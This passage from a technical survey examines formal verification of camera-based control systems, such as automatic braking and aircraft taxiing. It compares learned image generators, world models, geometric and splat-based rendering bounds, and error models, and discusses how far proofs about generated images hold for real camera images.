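Cai and colleagues' table of these results swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz. The rates above follow their main text, whose percentages match the counts. The results for the colour controller with attention layers come from 10 Hz, which the main text does not mention. At the same rate, the two kinds of controller give almost identical maps, so the difference between its 776 undecided cells and the 3,868 at 20 Hz is not evidence that attention makes verification easier.

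The number of cells proved depends mainly on the time between roundings. Rounding every tenth of a second proves 384 cells with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz. Rounding every fifth of a second proves 2,892 cells with two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 with one step at 5 Hz. A proof at 10 Hz does not apply to a car controlled at 20 Hz, but a designer could choose the slower controller because it is easier to verify. In these simulations, that choice would add 58 cells with collisions.

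### How much of the braking map depends on vision

A calculation that uses no images gives a baseline for these counts. In the released model, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller doesn't brake, and full braking adds another 5.40 m/s². A car at speed $v$ that never brakes therefore stops after about $v^2/5.06$ metres. Nearly 3,800 of the 10,000 cells are therefore safe whatever the perception network does, which is more than three-step unrolling could prove at 20 Hz. About 3,300 other cells contain a state from which even full braking comes too late. The controller's decisions can affect the verdict only in the remaining cells, which number fewer than 3,000.

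The property is also too weak. A controller that ignored the camera and always braked as hard as possible would be safe wherever safety is possible, but it would also stop a car 60 metres from the obstacle. The taxiing problem has no such trivial solution, because an aircraft that doesn't steer keeps any heading error and eventually leaves the runway.

The greyscale braking proofs cover many distances and speeds, but almost no variety in how the scene looks. The generator was trained with four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs restrict each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. All four fall within that range about once in 250 million random draws.

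### A surrogate without latent variables

If a proof restricts the latents to a very narrow range, it may be simpler to leave them out. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder that produces exactly one image for each state. A world model is a network that learns to imitate an environment, here by generating what the camera would see. The researchers object to latents mainly because nobody knows which range of values to verify.

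The decoder is trained to reproduce the image, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in these tasks are darker than the background. It is also trained so that the controller responds to the decoded image as it would to the real one, because a small error at the edge of a pendulum can matter more than a large one in the sky behind it. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, adding this second aim reduced a 95% bound on the gap between simulated and real trajectories from 0.111 to 0.093. The gain is modest, and the second aim ties the decoder to one controller, so changing the controller may require retraining the decoder.

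Geng and colleagues compared their decoder with a conditional GAN on three control exercises. They treated a cell as successful if all 100 simulated runs with the real images reached the goal. With the decoder, the verifier proved 85% of the successful cells for CartPole and 93% for a swinging pendulum, compared with 76% for both with the GAN. The results for the third exercise, driving a car up a hill, are contradictory. Read in the same way, the scores imply that the verifier approved every cell with the GAN, but they write that it rejected every cell.

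These exercises favour a decoder without latents because a program draws the same image whenever the state is the same, so the decoder has no variation to leave out. The GAN's latents, which the comparison let range from −0.8 to 0.8 as in the taxiing study, could only add images that never occur. On a real road, the light can change while the distance stays the same, and a decoder without latents would leave out that variation.

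A later revision of the work, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, investigates why the reachable sets are still wider than necessary. Geng and colleagues replaced the verifier's bounds on the controller's action with a close estimate of the true range, then measured how much narrower the reachable sets became for boxes of starting states of different sizes. The image generator and controller together caused between 67% and 78% of the excess width on average, depending on the task. Their share was 83% to 96% for boxes a tenth as wide as the full range, and 36% to 62% for boxes a hundredth as wide. For large boxes, then, better bounds on the networks would help more than better bounds on the dynamics.

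The closed loop also makes it harder to choose which variable to split in a cell. In CartPole, a rule that splits the variable with the most influence on the current action never splits the cart's speed, because a single image doesn't show speed, even though speed determines where the cart will be in the next image. That rule left 86% of the starting states undecided, while the action-guided rule described earlier, which is based on how actions diverge over later steps, left 8%.

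Their new braking problem has four variables, including the strength of the brakes and how much the car slows without them, neither of which is visible in the camera image. The property is also stricter than Cai and colleagues', because the car must stop before the obstacle but within 3.5 metres of it. A controller that always brakes fully would probably fail this test from many states. After 800 seconds, the best method left 56% of the starting states undecided. The percentages for the two problems are not comparable, because the new one covers only distances from 6 to 8 metres and speeds from 6 to 6.4 m/s, an area smaller than five cells of the original braking grid.

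### Latents that stand for physical conditions

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latents but give each one a physical meaning. Their colour model of the braking scene has a single latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. A proof over this full range is therefore easy to interpret, although it covers changes only in the sun's height and not in the weather. They collected 13,056 images from 240 simulated drives and trained the model on 150 of those drives.

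During verification, the latent may take a new value at every step, so the proof allows the sun to jump from the horizon to its highest point within a twentieth of a second. The proofs still hold for a constant sun, because that is one of the permitted sequences. However, the extra sequences make proofs harder to obtain, and a collision that the verifier finds might depend on a sequence of lighting conditions that no driver would ever meet.

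Akinwande and colleagues combine five analyses and apply the expensive ones only to cells that the cheaper ones have not settled:

1. Falsification, the random search described earlier, runs 5,000 simulations per cell and confirms each collision in higher-precision arithmetic.
2. Forward analysis bounds the reachable states step by step until the car has certainly stopped or the bounds allow a collision.
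3. Adaptive refinement divides the cell into up to 36 smaller ones (144 in three difficult cases) and also tunes the slopes of the bounding lines. Every part has to pass.
4. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. Backward analysis computes the states from which a collision is still possible, and shows that the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of them.

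With the last analysis, the verifier doesn't have to track the car until it stops. Suppose the forward bounds show that after three seconds the car is at least 10 metres away and travelling at no more than 5 m/s. Even without braking, it would stop within about 5 metres. The verifier can end the proof there, without bounding later images, for which its sets might have become too wide.

The table shows which analysis gave the result for each cell at 20 Hz. The greyscale column uses the GAN that Cai and colleagues released, and the colour column uses the new world model.

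| | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Collision found by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The greyscale result leaves no cell undecided. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided, all but one turned out to be safe, so the controller was safe in many more cells than their map could show. In the remaining cell, the new search found a collision that 5,000 earlier simulations had missed. Since nearly 3,800 cells are safe without any braking, at least 2,700 of the 6,536 proofs must depend on what the controller does. The result still covers only the narrow range of latents described above, because it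 uses the same GAN.

The cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 of the 1,043 hours. Akinwande and colleagues compare their total with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that figure for their 10 Hz controller, and there is no documented match between the two teams' hardware. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which method is faster.

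Unrolling made a big difference to the earlier results but settled only three cells here, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. One possible reason is that their forward analysis does not round the states up to whole grid cells after every step, so there is less multi-step error for unrolling to remove.

For the colour version, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been through the full procedure. If computing time rises as it did for greyscale, completing the map would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Each colour proof covers a wider range of conditions than a greyscale one. The colour version has only 34 more failing cells than the greyscale version, so the sudden changes in sunlight can have produced few false collisions.

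The bounds come from 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that they are sound against rounding errors.

### Why attention layers cost more

In Cai and colleagues' colour system, both the generator and the perception network contain an attention layer. Akinwande and colleagues found that verification with the released generator needed more memory than an H100 graphics processor has, so they replaced the generator with their world model. To get the colour result, they also had to replace the perception network with a convolutional one.

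A convolution multiplies neighbouring values by fixed weights, a linear operation that a verifier can follow exactly. Attention compares positions across the whole image and computes its weights from the image itself. In Cai and colleagues' colour controller, the attention layer works on a 16 × 16 grid, so it may compare 256 positions with one another and produce up to 65,536 scores. Bounds on products of uncertain values are loose, and the softmax makes each weight depend on many scores, so the verifier has to split the cell more often. Akinwande and colleagues describe efficient bounds for attention as an open problem.

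In Cai and colleagues' experiments, three-step verification took 374 hours for the convolutional system and 3,609 hours for the one with attention, almost ten times as long. One-step verification took 21 times as long for the system with attention. But that system also works in colour and has 22 convolutional layers instead of 8, so attention accounts for only part of the difference.

Akinwande and colleagues compared three perception networks more directly, giving each the same world model, the same difficult block of cells and a budget of 10 GPU-hours.

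| Perception network | Adjustable weights | Cells proved | GPU time per proved cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.166 m |

The first two networks are similar in size and accuracy, so the factor of about two between their times is the best available estimate of how much attention itself slows verification. The estimate comes from one region of one problem, and the times are approximate because up to three processes shared the processor. The original attention network takes five times as long as the small one, but it also has 15 times as many weights.

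An engineer who chooses the convolutional network because it is easier to verify has to accept an average distance error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original network.

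## Alternatives to a learned generator

The taxiing and braking proofs rely on image generators trained on examples, and nobody can confirm from a generator's weights that it draws a runway correctly. Some researchers instead calculate the image from the geometry of the scene or bound the output of a graphics program. Others leave images out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception network's errors.

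### Images from a formula

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) replaces the learned generator with a driving simulator. The simulator's configuration lists the road layout, the weather and the position of every pedestrian. The perception network must recover this configuration, or the parts that matter for driving, to within a tolerance. A separate reasoning module then uses these values to choose an action, so a change in traffic rules requires a new proof only for that module.

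A solver can check this property only if someone translates the simulator into logic. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave translating one to future work. In their experiment, a short script draws obstacles as single white pixels on a black square, and the network must raise an alert whenever an obstacle lies in the bottom half. The solver z3 proved that the network never misses such an obstacle. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3 × 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 × 5 and 434 seconds for 7 × 7. Another solver, CVC4, timed out at 7 × 7, and two others solved none of the three sizes.

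The paper gives 19,650 as the number of possible 7 × 7 images, counting only those with at most three obstacles. Running the network on all of them would be faster than the proof. However, the paper's stated input constraint only requires each pixel to be 0 or 1, and about 560 trillion images satisfy that. If the solver used no other constraint, the theorem covers far more than 19,650 images.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, had already found a scene that is simple enough to describe exactly but still involves perspective. A camera looks along a flat, straight road with a centre line and two side lines, under a black sky. If one unit of length is about five centimetres, as they suggest, the camera is one metre above the road. It can be up to two metres to either side of the centre line and can turn by up to 60° either way. The network estimates this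 offset and angle from a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Their method, Tiler, bounds the error in five steps:

1. Divide the offsets and angles into small cells, which Yang and Rinard call tiles.
2. For each cell, note the smallest and largest true value, $l$ and $u$.
3. Compute the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have anywhere in the cell. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every image the camera can take from that cell.
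4. Use an ordinary verifier to bound the network's estimate over the whole box, from $l'$ to $u'$.
5. The error in the cell is then at most $\max(u'-l,\;u-l')$.

The cells cover all the states, so the largest of these bounds holds for every image the camera can take.

Step 3 follows a ray from each pixel to the road. Suppose a ray meets the road five metres away, 10° off the road's direction. Across a cell half a centimetre wide and 0.1° high, that point moves sideways by about 1.4 centimetres. The edge of a side line fades from brightness 1.0 to 0.3 over ten centimetres, so the pixel's brightness can change by at most about 0.1.

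The box doesn't account for all the pixels moving together, so the cells have to be very small. Yang and Rinard used 960,000 of them, and the optimisation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Once the cells were more than twice as wide, the total time rose again because each problem contained many more undecided ReLUs.

The proven upper bounds are 63 centimetres for the offset error and 7.13° for the angle error. For 99% of the states, the bound on the offset error is about 13 centimetres. Sampling found actual errors of up to 46 centimetres and 4.08°, so the worst-case bounds are large mostly because of the network's own errors rather than loose verification.

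Their definition of error also covers images that several states can produce. The error is then the distance from the estimate to the furthest of the true values. The worn-out marker described earlier, which looks the same at one metre and at three, would therefore give an error of at least one metre whatever the network estimated.

Yang and Rinard point out that it is easy to check whether a new image lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's estimate must lie between that box's $l'$ and $u'$. But a photograph of a real road, with tyre marks and uneven light, would almost certainly lie outside every box.

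### A camera built from ReLUs

Modeling the camera as a neural network preserves the relationships between pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway, using weights set by hand instead of learned through training.

Perspective requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. They avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state through the places where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image. The network then only has to decide which pixels each edge crosses. This takes additions and comparisons of signs, and two nonzero numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when

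$$|a+b|-|a|-|b|=0.$$

ReLUs can compute absolute values, since $|a|=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. The construction needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge. A 16 × 16 pixel image therefore needs 17,408 ReLUs per edge, while the controller under test has 256.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network produces the same images as an ideal black-and-white camera. This can't be exactly true, because the camera's pixels switch abruptly from 0 to 1, while a ReLU network's output changes continuously. The expression above equals −2 when $a=1$ and $b=-1$, but only −0.02 when $a=0.01$ and $b=-1$, even though $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs in both cases. Turning both results fully "on" would require a threshold, which ReLUs can only approximate. A proof would have to account for the resulting error near every pixel boundary.

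Their safety proof must show that the aircraft stays out of an unsafe region during landing. They divide the states into 4,096 cubes, calculate how much the controller's output may vary within each cube, and use a verifier to check that it stays within that limit. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 at that rate would take about 86 hours. They report times for cubes 1 to 500 and for 100 random cubes. The safety analysis covers the next 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, or two seconds of flight.

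### Regions with the same image

A digital camera has a limited number of pixels, so a small movement may not change the image at all. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) divide space into "image-invariant" regions, within which the camera records identical images. The controller gives the same output throughout such a region, so the network only has to be run once per region and no neural network verifier is needed. They tested the method on a simulated drone that follows a road through various three-dimensional scenes.

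The size of these regions depends on distance and resolution. Suppose the edge of an object appears in pixel column $\lfloor 32/z\rfloor$ when the camera is $z$ metres away, where the brackets mean rounding down. The edge is in column 3 for every distance from just over 8 metres to 10.67 metres, so all those distances produce the same image. Closer to the object, column 15 covers only the 13 centimetres from 2 to 2.13 metres. Doubling the resolution splits the column 3 range in two at 9.14 metres. In a detailed scene, thousands of edges cross pixel boundaries at different camera positions, so the regions between those positions become tiny.

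Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore let the images in a region differ. A graphics renderer calculates a range for every pixel, and a neural network verifier analyses the resulting box of images. If the result is inconclusive, they refine the region. This is close to Yang and Rinard's third and fourth steps, but it works for scenes made of triangles instead of a single road with a known brightness formula.

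### Rendering every view at once

Modelling a real place by hand from triangles takes a lot of work. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from Gaussian splats, which a program can fit to ordinary photographs. A splat is a soft-edged ellipsoid with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Hundreds of thousands of them can look like a garden or an airport.

Their program, AbstractSplat, repeats each step of the normal rendering process with upper and lower bounds in place of single values. It uses linear bounds of the kind described earlier for neural networks. The steps can be followed for a splat five metres from a camera that may move sideways by up to ten centimetres:

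1. The program expresses the splat's position relative to the camera. This position also shifts by up to ten centimetres.
2. It projects the splat onto the image. With a focal length of 100 pixels, the splat's centre moves by up to two pixels, so it might be anywhere from one to three pixels away from the pixel being calculated.
3. It computes how strongly the splat covers that pixel. If $v$ is the offset in the image, $\Sigma$ the matrix that describes the splat's spread there and $o$ its opacity, the coverage is $a=o\exp(-\tfrac12 v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v)$. For an opacity of 0.8 and a spread of two pixels, $a$ lies between 0.26 and 0.71.
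4. It blends the splats, with nearer ones hiding those behind. A single white splat on a black background gives the pixel a brightness between 0.26 and 0.71.

With many splats, the order can change as the camera moves. Take a red and a blue splat, each covering 80% of a pixel, when either might be in front. The pixel's red value is 0.8 if red is in front and 0.16 if it is behind. A program that first sorts the splats and then bounds each place in the order separately has to allow red in both places, which gives an upper bound of 0.96. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by using an equivalent formula,

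$$C=\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j}\big(1-a_j\,I_{ij}\big),$$

where $c_i$ is a splat's colour and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if splat $j$ is in front of splat $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each splat now appears in the sum only once, so the upper bound for red is 0.8. In their own example with three splats, sorting gave a bound of 0.653, the new formula gave 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

The bounds still allow red and blue to reach 0.8 at the same time, a bright purple that no camera position produces. The long products also loosen the bounds when many splats overlap.

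Long, thin splats also loosen the bounds, because the third step inverts $\Sigma$. In one case, the entries of $\Sigma$ varied by about 1% or less, but the bounds on one entry of the inverse ran from 37.9 to 51.9. Li and colleagues use a series expansion to bound the inverse more tightly. They also retrained one scene with a penalty on thin splats, which visibly narrowed the bounds. The theorem then applies to the retrained scene, so someone has to check that this scene still resembles the real place.

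The table gives some of the results, with movements in each scene's own units. The average gap is the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour bounds. It can be at most 1.73, the distance from black to white.

| Scene | Splats | Camera movement | Image size | Time | Average gap, bounds | Average gap, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1, all directions | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
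| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10, one direction | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05, one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002, all directions | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5, all directions | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The shorter times in the last three rows come partly from treating the whole range of movement at once. For the pine trees, Li and colleagues divided the range into 200 parts. With 100 parts, the calculation took 48 minutes and the gap was 0.47.

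These bounds are sound but wide. In ten of the 13 tests, at least one pixel could be anything from black to white. A norm ball with a radius of 8/255 has a gap of 0.11 at every pixel, and such balls are already hard to verify on small photographs. The average gap for the tree stump is slightly wider, even though its camera hardly moves, and the average for the garden is ten times as wide. Li and colleagues did not pass their bounds to a perception network, and they leave closed-loop verification to future work. I expect a verifier to return "unknown" for many of these boxes unless someone splits the camera's range much more finely.

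On scenes available as both triangles and splats, AbstractSplat was between 1.3 and 17 times faster than the 2024 method of Habeeb and colleagues. It could also handle rotation, which the older method cannot. But for larger movements, the older method's bounds were tighter on average. For one view of the pine trees, the average gap was 0.05 with triangles and 0.24 with splats.

With splats, the scene can vary too. Li and colleagues computed bounds on the images as two trees changed colour, moved by up to a metre or became more transparent. An engineer could describe some changes in a real place this way without training a generator on examples of each.

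### Certifying a flat object against camera motion

Much of the difficulty in rendering comes from objects that hide one another. A traffic sign is flat, so no part of it can hide another part, and an exact formula gives its appearance from any camera position in front of it. Let $x$ be a point in the first image, written with a third coordinate of 1. If the camera turns and moves, the same point on the sign appears at

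$$x'\;\propto\;\Big(R+\frac1h\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)x,$$

where $R$ and $t$ convert positions from the first camera's coordinates to the second's, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the sign, and $h$ is the sign's distance from the first camera along that direction. Dividing the result by its third coordinate gives the position in the image. (The formula leaves out the camera's own scaling.) Such a mapping from one plane to another is called a homography.

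The earlier proofs about rotated photographs can be extended to a camera that moves in three dimensions. *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) points out that a norm ball large enough to cover such motion would be too loose to be useful. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem and derives a closed-form mapping to address it. Like DeepG, Lipschitz optimisation uses a limit on a function's rate of change to bound the function's values between sampled points.

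A homography is exact only for the plane it describes. Suppose a sign is 10 metres away, a wall is 20 metres away, and the focal length is 800 pixels. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, the sign shifts by 40 pixels in the image and the wall by 20, but a homography for the sign would shift both by 40. A proof about a photograph of the whole street therefore needs a separate model for the background, including the strip of wall that the sign hid before the camera moved.

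### Bounding the error instead of the image

An error model replaces the camera and the perception network with a statement about their combined effect, such as "the estimated distance is within 0.25 metres of the true distance". A safety proof then involves only a few variables and no pixels.

One can also work backwards from the safety requirement to find which errors are acceptable. Suppose a car should stay one metre from a lane marker, and at each step the controller corrects half of the deviation it perceives. If the true distance is $d$ and the estimate is too high by $e$, the next distance is

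$$d'=1+\tfrac12(d-1)-\tfrac12e.$$

We want the car to stay between 0.2 and 1.8 metres from the marker. At one metre, any error between −1.6 and 1.6 metres is acceptable. At 0.2 metres, the acceptable range is −2.4 to 0.8 metres, because an estimate that is too low steers the car away from the marker. If every estimate meets these limits, the car stays within the desired distances. Proving this takes only arithmetic. Astorga and colleagues call such a condition a perception contract. It is more useful than a fixed tolerance because it is strict only where an error could be dangerous.

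*Verifying Controllers With Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* presents a method that builds a simple approximation of the perception network and checks it together with the controller, using program-analysis tools such as CBMC. Making the approximation more precise also makes it larger. The case studies, a lane-following car and an agricultural robot, measure how precision changes with lighting, road surface and type of plant. The method proves that the system is safe with the approximation in place of the network, but it estimates from data how well the approximation fits the network, so the proof does not show that the network meets the contract on real images.

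This difference matters even if a network meets its contract on all 10,000 independent test images, because that result shows with 95% confidence only that the network violates the contract on fewer than about 0.03% of such images. At 20 images per second, a violation could still occur roughly every three minutes. Many violations may be harmless, but the proof does not cover what happens after one.

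A probabilistic model can include the network's mistakes instead of assuming there are none. In a case study of an experimental system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways, the analysts replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They counted how often the network gave each answer for each true position in a representative set of images, and used these frequencies to calculate probabilities for the whole system. The calculation can be exact for the model, but the frequencies are estimates. Confidence intervals can account for the limited number of images, but not for a set that doesn't represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

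Such a model usually also assumes that, given the true position, each mistake is independent of the one before. If the network is wrong on 2% of images, the chance of five independent mistakes in a row is about three in a billion. If low sun causes most of the mistakes, one mistake will probably be followed by another, and the chance of five in a row could be close to 2%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) objects more broadly that guarantees based on abstractions depend on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution, which may not hold in varied conditions.

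### Choosing what to trust

The table compares these approaches with a learned generator.

| Approach | Proved or estimated | Variation covered | What an engineer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | Proved for the generated images | The configuration and any latent variables | That the generator draws what the camera would record |
| Geometric formula | Proved for the idealised scene | Mainly the camera's position and angle | That the real scene is as simple as the formula |
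| Bounds through a renderer | Proved for the modelled scene | The camera's position and, with splats, also its angle and some changes to the scene | That the model matches the place, and the renderer matches the camera |
| Error model | Safety proved if the errors stay within the model; the errors estimated from data | Whatever the test images contain | That the test images represent later ones |

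Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise learned generators and error models because these have been tested only on samples, with no formal guarantee that they represent perception correctly. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own model. Geometry can be used to prove where an ideal camera would record the two edges of a runway, but not that a real runway looks like two white lines, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry report no comparison with photographs.

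People can inspect a formula's assumptions. A reader can see that Yang and Rinard's road has no shadows, but cannot tell from a GAN's weights which kinds of shadow it fails to draw. Geometry is therefore attractive for a runway, where markings have standard shapes and the camera's position causes much of the variation. Splats can capture far more detail of a warehouse or a single airport, but a proof about one site does not apply to the next. Nobody can model every public street in advance. An error model can use photographs from many streets, but it gives up the proof about perception itself.

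## What a proof about generated images says about real ones

A learned generator keeps the perception network inside the proof, but it takes the camera out. Suppose a verifier has proved a lane-marker cell. For every configuration $c$ in the cell and every latent value $z$ in the permitted set $Z$, we then know that

$$|P(G(c,z))-d(c)|\le\varepsilon.$$

On the road, we need the same inequality to hold for $P(x)$ for every image $x$ that the camera can record in configuration $c$. The proved statement implies this only if every such $x$ equals $G(c,z)$ for some $z$ in $Z$. The proof provides no evidence for this condition, because the verifier uses only two networks and some ranges of numbers, not photographs.

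A photograph practically never matches a generated image exactly, since slight camera noise is enough to make it differ from all of them. Any conclusion about real images therefore needs a separate argument that the generator can produce images close to them.

### Missing, unrealistic and mismatched images

Suppose the generator was trained only on images of dry roads. No latent value then produces an image of a wet night, with headlights reflecting off the tarmac beside the marker. The cell around two metres is still blue. A reader who takes "every image" to include wet nights will trust the network in conditions that nobody has examined. The verifier can't expose this mistake with a counterexample, because it searches only images that the generator can produce.

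A generator may also produce images that no camera would take, such as a marker with a grey smear across it. These don't weaken a proof, which just covers more images than it has to. But if the network misreads the smeared marker, the cell turns red, and the reader underestimates a network that works well on the road. Engineers can remove such images by narrowing the latent range, but this may also remove images that a camera would take.

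A generated image can be realistic but show a different configuration from the one it was generated for. Suppose the generator draws every marker 0.3 metres too far away, so that its image for 2 metres accurately shows a marker at 2.3 metres. An accurate perception network estimates 2.3 metres and fails at a tolerance of 0.25 metres. A network that underestimates every distance by 0.4 metres estimates 1.9 metres and passes. The proof map would be red for the accurate network and blue for the biased one. Inspecting the images wouldn't reveal the problem, since each could be a real photograph.

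### Asking people to judge the images

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, allow for some bad images in the property itself. They use a separate generator $G_k$ for each handwritten digit $k$, and call a classifier $f$ $\delta$-correct if, for every digit,

$$\Pr_{z}\big[f(G_k(z))=k\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Their stricter notion of global robustness requires the right label for all latent values near $z$ as well, again for at least a share $1-\delta$ of the draws.

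Choosing $\delta$ requires knowing how many generated images match their intended labels. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated images to five people, who correctly identified 96. All five people rated 63 of the images near-perfect, and another 26 were at worst "perturbed but clearly identifiable". At least one person found 8 of the images hard to identify, and 4 were rubbish or misread. These counts add up to 101. Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier should give the intended label to at least 89% of the images, or 96% to match people.

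A proof over every latent value would therefore be the wrong requirement for this generator, because the classifier would have to answer "7" for a scribble. Allowing failures on 4% of images would not distinguish a classifier that fails only on the scribbles from one that reads the scribbles as intended and fails on an equal number of clear digits. The 4% figure is also imprecise, because 4 bad images in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1% and 10%.

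This uncertainty affects how to interpret their comparison of eight classifiers, all of which scored above 99% on the ordinary test set. The classifier with the best test score (99.90%) scored worst on images from a standard generator (97.84%), and the one with the worst test score (99.17%) scored best on them (99.64%). The generator may have exposed weaknesses that the test set missed. But the scores on its images differ by less than two percentage points, and if a few per cent of those images are scribbles, the differences may only reflect how each classifier labels scribbles.

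Fijalkow and Gupta also checked how much the choice of generator matters. They trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half, and got similar scores from both. They conclude that the choice matters little if the generator is good. However, when they trained a generator on digits that a program had rotated, sheared and shifted, the eight scores fell to between 92.82% and 97.66%. Agreement between generators trained on two random halves of one collection can't show which kinds of images the collection lacks, because both halves lack them too.

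### Searching for the nearest generated image

People who rate generated images cannot notice the ones that are missing. The collapsed runway generator described earlier, which drew only the gaps between centre-line dashes, might have done well in such a survey. Katz and colleagues therefore start from the other side. For each training image $x_i$ with configuration $c_i$, they compute the Euclidean distance to the closest image that the generator can produce:

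$$r_i=\min_{z\in Z}\|x_i-G(c_i,z)\|_2.$$

They solve this with an optimisation method built on a neural network verifier. A large $r_i$ then shows that the generator can't produce the image, whereas a large value from an ordinary search might only mean that the search missed the right latent value. Their recall metric is the share of images for which $r_i$ is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that each of the 128 pixels changed by about 0.09.

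The metric clearly separated the collapsed generator from the one Katz and colleagues kept. For the collapsed generator, the worst-matched training image contained large parts of a dash that were missing from the closest generated image. For the kept generator, the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. They also used the metric to check their decision to cut the latent range to ±0.8. Shrinking $Z$ can only increase the distances, so a cut that removes artefacts may also remove good matches, but this one hardly changed recall.

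They also compared how the perception network behaves on real and generated images. Its estimates were about equally noisy on both, and the aircraft followed similar paths from nine starting positions. These checks are useful because they concern the network's output. However, the "real" images came from a flight simulator, and the recall metric used the same images that had trained the generator. Those images all show one 200-metre stretch of runway, so a skid mark further along could not have lowered the recall.

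### Scores on images the generator has not seen

Akinwande and colleagues measured fidelity on images held out from their own models' training. They report the root mean square error (RMSE) per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the structural similarity (SSIM). The last column of the table gives the typical Euclidean distance between whole images, which is the RMSE multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values.

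| Scene | Generator | RMSE | SSIM | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 8 × 16 grey | GAN used in the proofs | 0.041 | 0.849 | 0.46 |
| Taxiing, 8 × 16 grey | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 | 0.36 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 grey | GAN used in the proofs | 0.186 | 0.449 | 6.0 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 grey | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 | 5.3 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 colour | GAN with attention | 0.191 | 0.489 | 10.6 |
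| Braking, 32 × 32 colour | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 | 6.5 |

The greyscale braking GAN reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses much of its structure. This matters for the results in the section on control loops, because the only complete braking map, with 6,536 proved cells, relies on that GAN.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the GANs, because Akinwande and colleagues generated one image per test frame with the GAN's latent variables at the middle of their range, whereas computing the recall metric involves searching for the best values. The taxiing GAN's score therefore probably understates how closely it can match the test frames. Using the middle values makes little difference for the greyscale braking GAN, since the proofs keep its latents within ±0.01 of them.

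Cai and colleagues did not publish the images used to train the braking GANs. If those images showed another road, or came from an older version of the simulator, that difference partly explains the low scores. But anyone applying the proofs to the new road would face the same problem. In the taxiing comparison, the GAN scored lower than the world models even though its training data included the test frames.

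### From pixel distance to an error in metres

None of these scores measures how wrong the perception network might be on a real image, but a short calculation can connect them to that error. The calculation is this reference's own.

Let $x$ be a real image taken in configuration $c$, and suppose that some generated image $\hat x=G(c,z)$, with $z$ in $Z$, lies within a distance $r$ of it. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the perception network, which means that its estimates for two images never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the images. If the cell is proved with tolerance $\varepsilon$, then

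$$|P(x)-d(c)|\;\le\;|P(x)-P(\hat x)|+|P(\hat x)-d(c)|\;\le\;Lr+\varepsilon.$$

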